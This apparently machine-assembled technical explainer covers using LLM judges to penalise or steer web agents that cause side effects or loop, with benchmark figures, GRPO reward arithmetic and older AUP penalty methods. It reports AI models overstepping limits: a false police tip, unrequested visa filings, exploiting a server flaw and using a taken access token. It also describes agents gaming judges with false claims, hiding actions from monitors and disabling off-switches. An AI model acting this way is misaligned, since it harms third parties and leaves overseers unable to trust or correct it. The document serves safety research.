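# Using judge feedback during training and at inference to penalise or redirect AI agents that cause side effects or loop

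## Side effects, loops and the two uses of a judge

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps. A judge is a second model that reads the record of the agent's work and grades it. Developers mostly use judges to check whether an agent finished its task, but a judge can also look for two common faults: side effects, where the agent changes something the task didn't require it to change, and loops, where it repeats itself without making progress.

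A judge's verdict on side effects or loops has two uses. During training, a developer can subtract points from the agent's reward each time the judge finds one of these faults, which should make the fault rarer. During a live run, software can act on the verdict at once by blocking an action or steering the agent towards a different one. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a paper about measuring how well judges grade web agents, briefly proposes both uses. Judges are often wrong, though, and most of the difficulty lies in how an agent responds to being trained against a fallible judge or interrupted by one.

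### What a judge reads and what it looks for

The full record of a run is a trajectory. For a web agent, Lù and colleagues write it as a sequence:

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Each o is an observation of the browser, each r is the reasoning the agent wrote before acting, and each a is an action such as a click or typing. The browser executes the action and produces the next observation. Judges seldom see all of this. They commonly get the user's goal, the list of actions with the agent's reasoning, and the last page the agent reached, so they have only the agent's own account of much of what happened in between. Researchers also call judges monitors, critics, reviewers or classifiers.

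A side effect is an unnecessary change that the agent makes to the world while pursuing its task, and that the user did not ask for. If a user asks for one phone charger and the agent orders it along with several unrelated products, the task succeeds, but the extra orders are a side effect. The definition says "unnecessary" because an agent can't always avoid unwanted changes. The textbook section *Social Impact* gives the example of a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over a cat, but that may have no way to avoid running over ants outdoors. Such a robot can go wrong in too many ways for a designer to list them all for every task, which is why it makes sense to have a model read what happened and judge it instead of checking it against a fixed list.

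A loop is a repeated sequence of actions that makes no progress towards the goal. For example, an agent might fill in half a form, click a "Continue" button that the site has disabled until the other half is complete, see the same page, and click again. Loops usually do no damage, but they waste time and computing, and the agent may run out of steps before it finishes. They also tend to be visible from the list of actions alone, whereas spotting a side effect takes some understanding of what the user wanted.

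### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes a recent case. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model filled it in, writing that it might have information and remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street in question, although the page contained no description of anyone. Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached an investigator.

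The model's instructions read like an attempt at the list that no designer can complete. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes them as barring the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms. A judge with a general question about unnecessary actions might have caught the tip. The judge might also have allowed it, because the model's task was to perform example tasks on the page, and sending a form is arguably one of those. Anthropic interpreted the tip as example content, not an attempt to mislead anyone.

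Other incidents involved more effort on the model's part. One model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) counts twenty visa applications filed through the US State Department's site during tests, one in May and nineteen in August, none of which the department had processed when they came to light. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool that it needed for an analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence": when the model cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.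 (The company also keeps a log of overeager actions by its coding agents.)

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not say how many incidents occurred, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs was affected, so it is unknown how common such actions are. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It found most of the cases by reading old transcripts, including the police tip, which it discovered about ten weeks after the model sent it. A judge that reviews transcripts that late can still supply material for training, but it cannot prevent the tip. Anthropic has since built tooling to block such actions, and reports that the tooling stopped all of the published cases in tests.

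### Why a reward for success misses both faults

Many agents learn through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-reward attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes the usual reward as +1 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every earlier step. Attempts last between 50 and 200 steps.

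Under that scheme, the agent that bought only the charger earns 1, and so does the agent that bought the charger and four other things. The extra purchases were part of a successful run, so training makes them more likely too. An agent that clicked a dead button thirty times before finding the right field also earns 1. If the loop uses up the step limit, the agent earns 0, the same as for any other failure. The workarounds on the university server and the state database are worse because they helped the model towards completing its task, so a reward for success alone would favour them over stopping.

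Discounting gives some protection against loops. The designer multiplies a reward that arrives at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later success is worth less. With γ at 0.99, thirty wasted clicks cut the value of success by about a quarter. But thirty steps spent checking the order before paying reduce it by the same amount, and discounting penalises side effects only if they take extra steps.

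### The verdict as a penalty in training

The direct remedy is to put the judge's verdicts into the reward:

reward = task reward − λₛ × side-effect verdict − λₗ × loop verdict

Each verdict is 1 if the judge flags the fault and 0 if it does not. The developer picks the weights λₛ and λₗ, which set the size of each penalty. With λₛ at 0.5 and λₗ at 0.2, a successful run with a side effect earns 0.5, and a failed run that looped earns −0.2.

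How large a penalty has to be depends on how the training method uses rewards. Hu and colleagues name GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, as a dominant method for agents that learn by interacting with an environment. GRPO has no absolute standard of a good reward. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others in the group:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

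Training then makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version, every action in the attempt gets the same advantage, so a penalty for one bad purchase at step 40 also counts against the sensible search at step 3. The method needs many groups to distinguish the actions that caused the penalties from those that didn't.

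Take a group of four attempts. Two fail and earn 0. Two succeed and earn 1, but one of the two causes a side effect, which the judge correctly flags. Writing λ for the side-effect penalty, the harmful success earns 1 − λ, and the group average is (1 + 1 − λ + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or (2 − λ) ÷ 4. The harmful success stays above average as long as

1 − λ > (2 − λ) ÷ 4

which simplifies to λ < 2/3. Below that value GRPO still reinforces the harmful behaviour, only more weakly than the clean success. The table gives each attempt's distance from the group average; dividing by the standard deviation changes the sizes but not the signs.

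| Penalty λ | Group average | Clean success | Harmful success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | +0.67 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.625 | −0.125 |

In this group, a penalty set at half the value of success does not discourage side effects, though a developer might reasonably expect it to.

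The threshold depends on the results in the group. If k of n attempts succeed, and m of those successes have a side effect, the penalty λ must exceed (n − k) ÷ (n − m) for the harmful successes to score below average. If all four attempts succeed and one is harmful, any penalty is enough. If the only success is harmful, the penalty must exceed 1. A fixed penalty therefore works on easy tasks but can fail on hard ones, where the only successful attempt may be harmful. However, if all four attempts succeed with the same side effect, they all earn 1 − λ and every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing, whatever the size of the penalty.

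A penalty above 1 ranks a harmful success below a plain failure. The developer may want that where the harm is serious, but an agent that does nothing never causes a side effect, so a heavy enough penalty makes doing nothing attractive. Mistaken flags make it more attractive. Suppose that in the group of four, with λ at 1, the judge misses the real side effect and flags the clean success by mistake. The clean success is then 0.25 below average and the harmful one 0.75 above, so training reinforces the harmful success as strongly as it should have reinforced the clean one.

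A gentler alternative is screening, in which the developer drops flagged attempts from training. In the example, that leaves one clean success and two failures. Training then reinforces the clean success and neither reinforces nor penalises the harmful one.

### The verdict as a way to steer a run

Steering changes what the agent does next and leaves its weights alone. A developer has roughly five options once a judge has flagged something:

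- Warn the agent. The judge's finding goes into the text that the agent reads before its next step, for instance that it has clicked the same button four times and the page has not changed. The agent remains free to ignore it.
- Block the action and explain why. The judge reads each proposed action before it takes effect, and the agent gets a refusal with a reason, so that it can look for another way. This could have kept the false tip from reaching the police website. The price is a pause for the judge before every action, or at least before every risky one.
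- Undo the damage and retry. The system restores an earlier state, such as a saved copy of the files, and the agent tries again from there. This suits code in a repository. It is no help with an email or a submitted form.
- Choose among several attempts. The agent proposes several next actions, or completes several runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the environment), and the judge picks the best. Computing costs rise with the number of attempts, and so does the chance that the winner is one that the judge has overrated.
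- Stop the run, and hand the task back to a person. For a loop that nothing else has broken this may be the sensible course, though a false alarm then costs the user the whole task.

These options differ more in timing than in severity. Blocking an action requires judging it before its consequences are known. An action can be undone and retried after its consequences appear, provided they are reversible. A mistaken penalty during training affects every later run because it changes the weights, whereas a mistaken intervention at inference spoils only one.

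### How wrong a judge can be

A judge can score well on one measure of its mistakes and badly on another. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad. Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the judge flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision depends on the other two and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly bad.

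Even a fairly accurate judge has poor precision when faults are rare. For example, if 50 of 1,000 trajectories contain a side effect, a judge with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags are correct, a precision of about 30%. If half of the trajectories contained side effects, the same judge would have a precision of about 89%.

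When a judge checks every action during a run, small error rates add up. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it will block at least one action in about 39% of harmless 50-step runs and 87% of harmless 200-step runs.

In training, what counts is the gap between how often the judge flags bad attempts and how often it flags harmless ones. On average a harmful attempt loses λ × recall and a harmless attempt loses λ × false-positive rate, so the penalty that actually tells them apart is

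λ × (recall − false-positive rate)

The effective penalty for the judge above is 0.7λ. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall but an effective penalty of zero. If a judge's errors were random and stayed the same while the agent learned, raising λ would make up for the weaker penalty, and running more attempts would let the errors cancel out.

The judge's error rates can change during training, and this is the central difficulty. The reward depends on the judge's verdict rather than on the side effect itself, so a penalty trains the agent to avoid being flagged, which is not always the same as behaving better. An agent can avoid the flag by buying only the charger, but also by buying the extra products on a page the judge never sees, or by writing reasoning that presents them as part of the order. Training reinforces whichever of these the agent happens to find. Getting a high score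 in a way the score's designers did not intend is called reward hacking. *Social Impact* gives the example of a cleaning robot that makes messes to earn a reward for cleaning them up. Judges can be fooled even before any training. Lù and colleagues describe one that accepted an agent's false claim to have applied a search filter and passed the run. If training rewards claims like that, the judge's recall falls as the agent's score improves, and the developer may mistake the drop in flags for a drop in side effects. Steering does not alter the weights, so an agent cannot learn to fool the judge in this way from one run to the next. Within a run, however, a blocked agent can look for another route to the same end, as Claude did when it met a fee or a tool it could not reach.

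## How well LLM judges recognise side effects and loops: AgentRewardBench

AgentRewardBench, a benchmark that Lù and colleagues published in April 2025, remains the main source of figures on how well judges recognise side effects and loops. It contains 1,302 web-agent trajectories, each reviewed by an expert. It came with a proposal to use judges' verdicts on side effects and loops as training penalties or to steer agents. The judges of early 2025 were probably good enough at recognising loops for this purpose, but their verdicts on side effects contained little information, and in at least one case apparently none.

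### How the benchmark works

The trajectories come from five existing sets of web tasks. In WebArena, agents work on copies of ordinary sites such as a shop and a forum, and VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images. AssistantBench consists of questions that need research on the open web. Tasks in WorkArena and its harder extension, WorkArena++, involve business software. The models used as agents were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B.

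Six experts reviewed the runs and recorded for each one whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused unintended side effects, and whether it repeated actions unnecessarily. Side effects take some thought to judge because they can involve almost the same clicks as the task itself. In one VisualWebArena task, the agent has to find the newest advertisement for a white Google Pixel phone and leave a comment offering $10 less than the seller's price. If it also posted a comment under another listing, that would be a side effect.

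The figures for side effects and loops come from a simplified judge that Lù and colleagues designed, which calls a model once per run. The prompt holds the usual partial record of the run, with the last page given either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's elements. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers four questions in order, on success, side effects, how close to optimal the run was, and looping. Because one call covers all four questions, adding verdicts on side effects and looping to a success verdict takes almost no extra computation, but the model never examines the actions one by one for harm.

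*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reuses the questions but moves the one about success to the end, so that the judge has to consider possible problems before deciding whether the agent succeeded.

### Results for the two faults

| Fault and judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Loops, GPT-4o | about 80% | about 97% |
| Side effects, GPT-4o | about 8% | about 92% |
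| Side effects, range across judges | 6.5% to 14% | 32% to 92% |

GPT-4o found nearly every loop, and four in five of its loop flags were right. It also found nearly every side effect, but more than nine in ten of its side-effect flags were wrong. Other models flagged side effects less often and missed more of them, and about six in seven flags from the most precise of these models were still wrong.

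The effect of these percentages in training depends on how many runs had a side effect. That number appears to be 72, because recall is the share of those runs that a judge catches, and the published recalls all match multiples of 1/72, from 23/72 to 66/72. This count is inferred from rounded figures, not published. The total number of runs is better supported. The scoring script in McGill NLP's *agent reward bench*, the benchmark's software package, uses the test split by default, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which reuses the released judges, reports 1,106 runs in that split. The base rate would then be 72 in 1,106, or 6.5%.

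A later experiment supports the inference. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran newer judges on 292 trajectories from the same test split. Experts had marked 19 of these, also 6.5%, as having side effects.

With these numbers, GPT-4o's side-effect verdicts come out roughly as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| No side effect | 791 | 243 | 1,034 |
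| All runs | 857 | 249 | 1,106 |

A developer who subtracted a penalty for each flag would penalise about 92% of the harmful runs and about 76% of the clean ones. The judge with the lowest precision did even worse. Its precision of 6.5% equals the base rate, so it did no better than flagging runs at random, and its false-positive rate must have been about the same as its recall.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be the experts' mistakes, since a reviewer can easily overlook a stray change in the middle of a long run. But correcting such mistakes would still leave the figures low. Even if the experts had missed as many side effects as they found, and GPT-4o had flagged every one they missed, its precision would rise from 8% to only 16%.

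### Why side effects are harder

Part of the gap arises because loops are probably much more common than side effects in these runs. If half of the runs contained a loop, GPT-4o's loop figures would correspond to a false-positive rate of about 24%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision on a fault that occurs in 6.5% of runs would be about 22%. Rarity alone could therefore explain a fall in precision from 80% to 22%, but something else must explain the further fall to 8%.

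A measure that doesn't depend on the base rate confirms a real difference in skill between recognising loops and recognising side effects. Subramanian tested Kev-4B, a small model that answers each question with a probability instead of a verdict, and reported its AUROC, which is how often it would give a randomly chosen bad run a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.93 for loops and 0.62 for side effects.

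The side-effect question probably causes many of the false alarms because it combines two conditions, that an action was unnecessary and that it had an unintended effect. Unnecessary actions are common in these trajectories. Only 32% of the runs that Subramanian used were successful, and a failing agent tends to open the wrong menus, go back and try again. Hardly any of this changes anything outside the browser window. A judge that gives most weight to the first condition will flag most of the runs, which is roughly what GPT-4o did. Giving most weight to unnecessary actions does little harm when judging loops, because the unnecessary repetition is the fault.

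Deciding whether an action was necessary also requires knowing what else the agent could have done. For example, a judge that has never used the site may be unable to determine whether a user must create an account before saving an item. A judge can detect that the agent clicked the same button nine times without this knowledge.

The simplified judge also sees only the last page of a run, so it can miss a side effect that happened at step 12 and left no trace on the final page at step 40. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found a similar weakness in judges of phone agents. Among runs that at least four out of five judging methods got wrong with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the most common cause was that the methods relied too heavily on the final screenshot and missed what had happened earlier. Giving a plain judge 48 screenshots instead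 of one raised its accuracy on task success by between 2.4 and 7 percentage points, depending on the model. Nobody has measured the gain for side effects, but it is probably larger, because side effects are less likely than success to be visible at the end of a run.

The judge does have the agent's own explanation of every step. Lù and colleagues found that judges often accepted this explanation even where the page contradicted it, as with the search filter that an agent claimed to have applied. Their analysis covered verdicts on success, but the weakness matters at least as much for side effects. An agent usually won't mention a setting it changed by accident, and it will usually justify a deliberate change as necessary for the task.

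One remedy is to give the judge a record of what changed instead of the explanation. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks, the judge gets the task, the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made, and one criterion to check, but not the trajectory. Gemini 3 Flash reached 96.7% precision and 98.1% recall as the judge. Those figures aren't comparable with AgentRewardBench's, because checking a specific criterion is far easier than answering an open question about unwanted changes. Still, a log of changes is direct evidence of side effects, and it removes the agent's chance to persuade the judge otherwise. *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark with 516 labelled trajectories, tests judges that can use tools to inspect the environment.

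### What these verdicts would do as a penalty

The effective penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by causing the side effect. Suppose clean conduct succeeds with probability s₁ and harmful conduct with probability s₂, and success is worth 1. If the judge flags successes and failures at the same rate, then on average

advantage of clean conduct = (s₁ − s₂) + λ × (recall − false-positive rate)

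Clean conduct does better only if the last term is larger than s₂ − s₁, the amount by which the harmful method increases the chance of success.

Papers on judges usually report precision instead of the false-positive rate. With a known base rate, one can convert:

recall − false-positive rate = recall × (precision − base rate) ÷ (precision × (1 − base rate))

For GPT-4o on side effects, this comes to about 0.15. For the judge with the highest precision (14%), it is 0.57 times that judge's recall, so no judge in the 2025 results can have scored above about 0.52.

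If success earns a reward of 1 and the harmful method succeeds 20 percentage points more often than the clean one, a perfect judge gives the clean method the higher average reward with any penalty above 0.2. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap of 0.15 means the penalty has to exceed about 1.3. But GPT-4o flags 76% of clean runs, so a penalty of that size takes about 1 from a clean run on average, which cancels the whole reward for success. An agent that stops at the first page and isn't flagged does just as well.

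Screening looks better on the same figures. Dropping every run that GPT-4o flagged would cut the share of harmful runs from 6.5% to 2.4%, but it would also discard 77% of the data. Of the 1,106 runs, 249 would remain, 6 of them harmful. For steering, a system that interrupted agents based on these verdicts would disturb three out of four clean runs.

For loops, by contrast, GPT-4o's gap is about 0.73 if half of the runs loop, so a penalty of ordinary size would have most of its intended effect.

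### Which false alarms cancel out

How much a judge with a 76% false-positive rate harms training also depends on which attempts it wrongly flags, because GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task.

Some judges flag attempts more because of the task than because of anything the agent did. For instance, a judge that flags all public comments will flag every attempt at the phone-listing task. Each attempt's reward and the group average then both fall by λ, so the false alarms cancel exactly. The only drawback is that the flags don't distinguish the attempt that really did post an extra comment.

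Other false alarms are random, with the judge flagging one clean attempt and passing another much like it. These don't cancel within a group, but they favour no kind of behaviour, so their effect averages out over enough groups. With GPT-4o's figures, that can take many groups, because the penalty on a clean run has a standard deviation of 0.42λ, while the average penalties on harmful and clean runs differ by only 0.15λ.

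Lowering λ doesn't always reduce this noise, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take four clean successes, of which the judge wrongly flags three. The flagged attempts earn 1 − λ and the other one earns 1. The group average is 1 − 0.75λ and the standard deviation is 0.43λ, so the advantages are

flagged: −0.25λ ÷ 0.43λ ≈ −0.58

unflagged: 0.75λ ÷ 0.43λ ≈ +1.73

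λ drops out. A penalty of 0.01 pushes the model as hard as a penalty of 1, and in this group the push comes entirely from the judge's mistakes. The same thing happens whenever all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, which is common on very easy and very hard tasks. A developer can avoid it by leaving out the division, or by skipping groups where the task rewards don't differ.

False alarms do lasting damage when they depend on how much the agent does. A run with more clicks gives the judge more actions to flag. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge flags 85% of clean runs in which the agent explores the site and 60% of clean runs in which it goes straight to an answer. The penalty then lowers the average reward for exploring by 0.25λ relative to going straight to an answer. This happens in every group, so more data won't average it away. If exploring raises the success rate from 40%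 to 55%, any λ above 0.6 makes it a losing choice. At λ = 0.6, a judge with GPT-4o's gap of 0.15 applies an effective penalty of only 0.09 to actual side effects, so training would lower the agent's success rate before it reduced side effects.

AgentRewardBench does not break down the false alarms by run length or number of actions, so we don't know what share of GPT-4o's 791 false alarms belongs in this last group. That share is probably large if the judge was mostly reacting to clicks that looked unnecessary.

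### Judges in 2026

AgentRewardBench's judge models are now old, and Subramanian's experiment of November 2026 is the most direct update. It used 100 trajectories from WebArena, 100 from WorkArena and 92 from VisualWebArena. Each judge received the goal, the list of steps with shortened reasoning, and the text of the final page, but no screenshots. Four of the judges were general models that write out their answers: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. The others were decision models, which are cheaper and return a probability for each question instead of text.

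Subramanian reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the two faults. The table below adds GPT-4o's F1 in 2025, calculated from its precision and recall on the full test split, and the F1 from flagging every run.

| Judge | Side-effect F1 | Loop F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging every run | 12% | not known |
| GPT-4o (2025) | about 14% | about 88% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 34.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 29.3% | 87.5% |
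| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 26.7% | 88.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 30.0% | 89.6% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 35.3% | 82.0% |
| Span-02 (decision model) | 6.5% | 82.5% |

Judges have barely improved at recognising loops in a year and a half. GPT-4o was already about as good as Opus 5.5, and the remaining errors may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as a loop. On side effects, GPT-4o scored barely higher than a judge that flags every run would. The general models have roughly doubled GPT-4o's score but are still poor. Opus 5.5 is right about 89% of the time when it calls a run successful, but far less often when it reports a side effect. The ranking of the judges on side effects means little, because there are only 19 harmful runs and catching one more raises recall by about five points.

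F1 also leaves open the quantity that matters for a penalty. With 19 harmful runs out of 292, only five combinations of correct and total flags give Opus 5.5 a score of exactly 30.0%. Three of them show the spread:

| Correct flags | All flags | Recall | False-positive rate | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 | 32% | 5% | 0.26λ |
| 9 | 41 | 47% | 12% | 0.36λ |
| 18 | 101 | 95% | 30% | 0.64λ |

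The least favourable of the five is the first row, and even that is better than GPT-4o's 0.15λ. The most favourable would be quite usable in training. Anyone who wants to use a judge's verdict as a penalty needs its recall and false-positive rate on their own agent's runs, since a single score can hide a difference this large. (Judges that check a coding agent's actions one at a time reach low false-positive rates, but they answer a narrower question.)

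A developer can also trade misses against false alarms, for example by requiring several judges to agree. Wang and colleagues tried this for success verdicts with six judging methods. Accepting a run when three of the six judged it successful gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%. Agreement helps less when the judges miss the same things, as they probably do with side effects, because they all read the same incomplete record.

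Newer benchmarks mostly don't measure how well judges recognise side effects or loops. McGill NLP's *AgentRewardBench Leaderboard* ranks judges by a single precision score, and *AJ-Bench* labels its trajectories only as positive or negative. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the closest successor, has 931 human-reviewed trajectories of phone agents. Its reviewers answered questions about side effects and repetition, but the benchmark scores judges only on success, and its released labels cover nothing else. So the best available estimate of how well current judges recognise side effects is based on 19 web trajectories recorded in early 2025 or before.

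Wang and colleagues tested how a judge's errors affect training, which AgentRewardBench did not do. They trained a phone agent, UI-TARS-7B, with GRPO on the easy tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark, changing only the source of the reward. The agent's best success rate was 54.6% with the benchmark's own rule-based checker, 45.4% with GPT-5-mini as the judge, 42.6% with GPT-5.2 and 39.9% with a Qwen model. These success rates follow the order of the judges' accuracy, except that GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, at 88.8%. GPT-5.2 missed a quarter of the real successes but seldom rewarded a failure, while Qwen caught nearly all the successes but rewarded many more failures.

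The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better, which suggests that rewarding bad runs is the more harmful error. The evidence is weak, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks when Wang and colleagues compared their final versions instead of their best ones. A judge of side effects makes the equivalent error when it misses a side effect and the run keeps its full reward. This would be a reason to prefer judges with high recall, but in AgentRewardBench GPT-4o achieved high recall only by flagging most of the clean runs as well.

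## Side-effect penalties computed without a judge: attainable utility preservation and SafeLife

Before language models could read and judge a trajectory, researchers computed side-effect penalties from the environment. Their agents were small reinforcement-learning programs that moved around a grid, and the penalty measured how much an agent's actions changed it. Researchers included the penalty in the reward with a weight λ, as they do with a judge's verdict.

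Some changes are part of the task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an agent that breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest path with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette too. With a penalty instead, even a modest one makes it worthwhile to walk round the vase, which takes only a few extra steps, while the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

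### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the best-known penalty of this kind, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer picks auxiliary goals, which need not be related to the task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could still collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

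penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty is a fraction of what the agent could have achieved after waiting one step. The auxiliary goals can be random because damage tends to affect many goals at once. For example, a broken vase affects every goal that involves vases, and spilled paint affects every goal that needs a clean floor. Five random goals were enough in the 2019 grids.

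A grid from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, shows how this works. A crate blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it straight down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a longer route and push it sideways. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version in which the straight push earns a visible reward of 45, but the designer's hidden score subtracts 10 for the stuck crate, leaving 35. The detour earns 43 on both scores. The table applies AUP with three auxiliary goals and invented values.

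| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push down | Push sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate in the middle of the room | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Crate against the right-hand wall | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Agent in the top-left square | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Penalty ÷ scale (2.6) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

If we ignore the small penalties on ordinary moves, the detour scores higher when λ × (0.69 − 0.12) exceeds the 2 points lost by taking it, so λ has to be above about 3.5. This doesn't require anyone to tell the agent that crates in corners are bad.

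Pushing the crate sideways makes the second goal easier, and AUP penalises that too. It penalises gains to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve none of its auxiliary goals afterwards, so disabling the switch raises all of their values, which a penalty on losses alone would not discourage.

The penalty weight λ also has an upper limit. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and makes the scaled penalty 1. A goal reward of 1 therefore becomes 1 − λ after the penalty, and in the 2019 experiments agents with λ above 1 never finished the task.

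### What the penalty compares the world with

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Other baselines look just as natural but give the agent bad incentives.

One possible baseline for the penalty is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues test it with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. The agent therefore scores higher if it interferes by taking the dish off the belt, even though the delivery has nothing to do with its task.

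Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer now gets the sushi, since that would have happened anyway. But if the task is to rescue a vase from a belt that would otherwise destroy it, the vase breaks in the comparison world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation.

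Comparing with inaction one step at a time removes that incentive, because the agent pays for each change only once. It misses delayed effects, though. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, doing nothing at that later step would have led to the same broken vase. The remedy is to simulate both branches some way into the future before comparing them. Turner and colleagues tested these choices on five grids:

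| Penalty | Crate in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling off-switch | Putting vase back | Blocking a pallet meant for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Change from starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Change from never acting | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Stepwise, no simulation | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
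| Stepwise, simulated ahead | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Stepwise, simulated, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

Putting the vase back is reward hacking, even though no judge was involved.

A penalty could also compare the result with what the user expected. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a similar, earlier method. The agent first looks for a plan that changes none of the features it is unsure about. If it finds no such plan, it asks a person which of those features it may change. This method requires a list of features and a person to answer.

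### SafeLife

Each test grid had a few dozen states and one possible side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves through this world and earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green patterns stand in the way, and some collapse if the agent merely walks past. The task reward does not depend on them. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from how they would have developed without the agent, and one disturbed pattern typically adds about 4.

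Learning values for many random goals would have taken far too long, so the experiment used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers then trained a network on what it saw to compress each view into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning to value this reward and 3.9 million training on the AUP reward, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm (PPO) without the penalty.

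| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static level | 28% | higher |
| Create patterns, static level with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns, level with random new cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns, static level | about 75% | about equal |

Surprisingly, the penalty raised the task reward. The paper suggests that it may have guided the agent's learning, but did not test this. Another agent was penalised for every cell that differed from the starting state. It had fewer side effects than the AUP agent on two of the static tasks, but usually earned no reward where new cells kept appearing by themselves, as one would expect with the starting state as the baseline.

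The result depended heavily on the weight. On the first task, Turner and colleagues varied the final value of λ:

| Final λ | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

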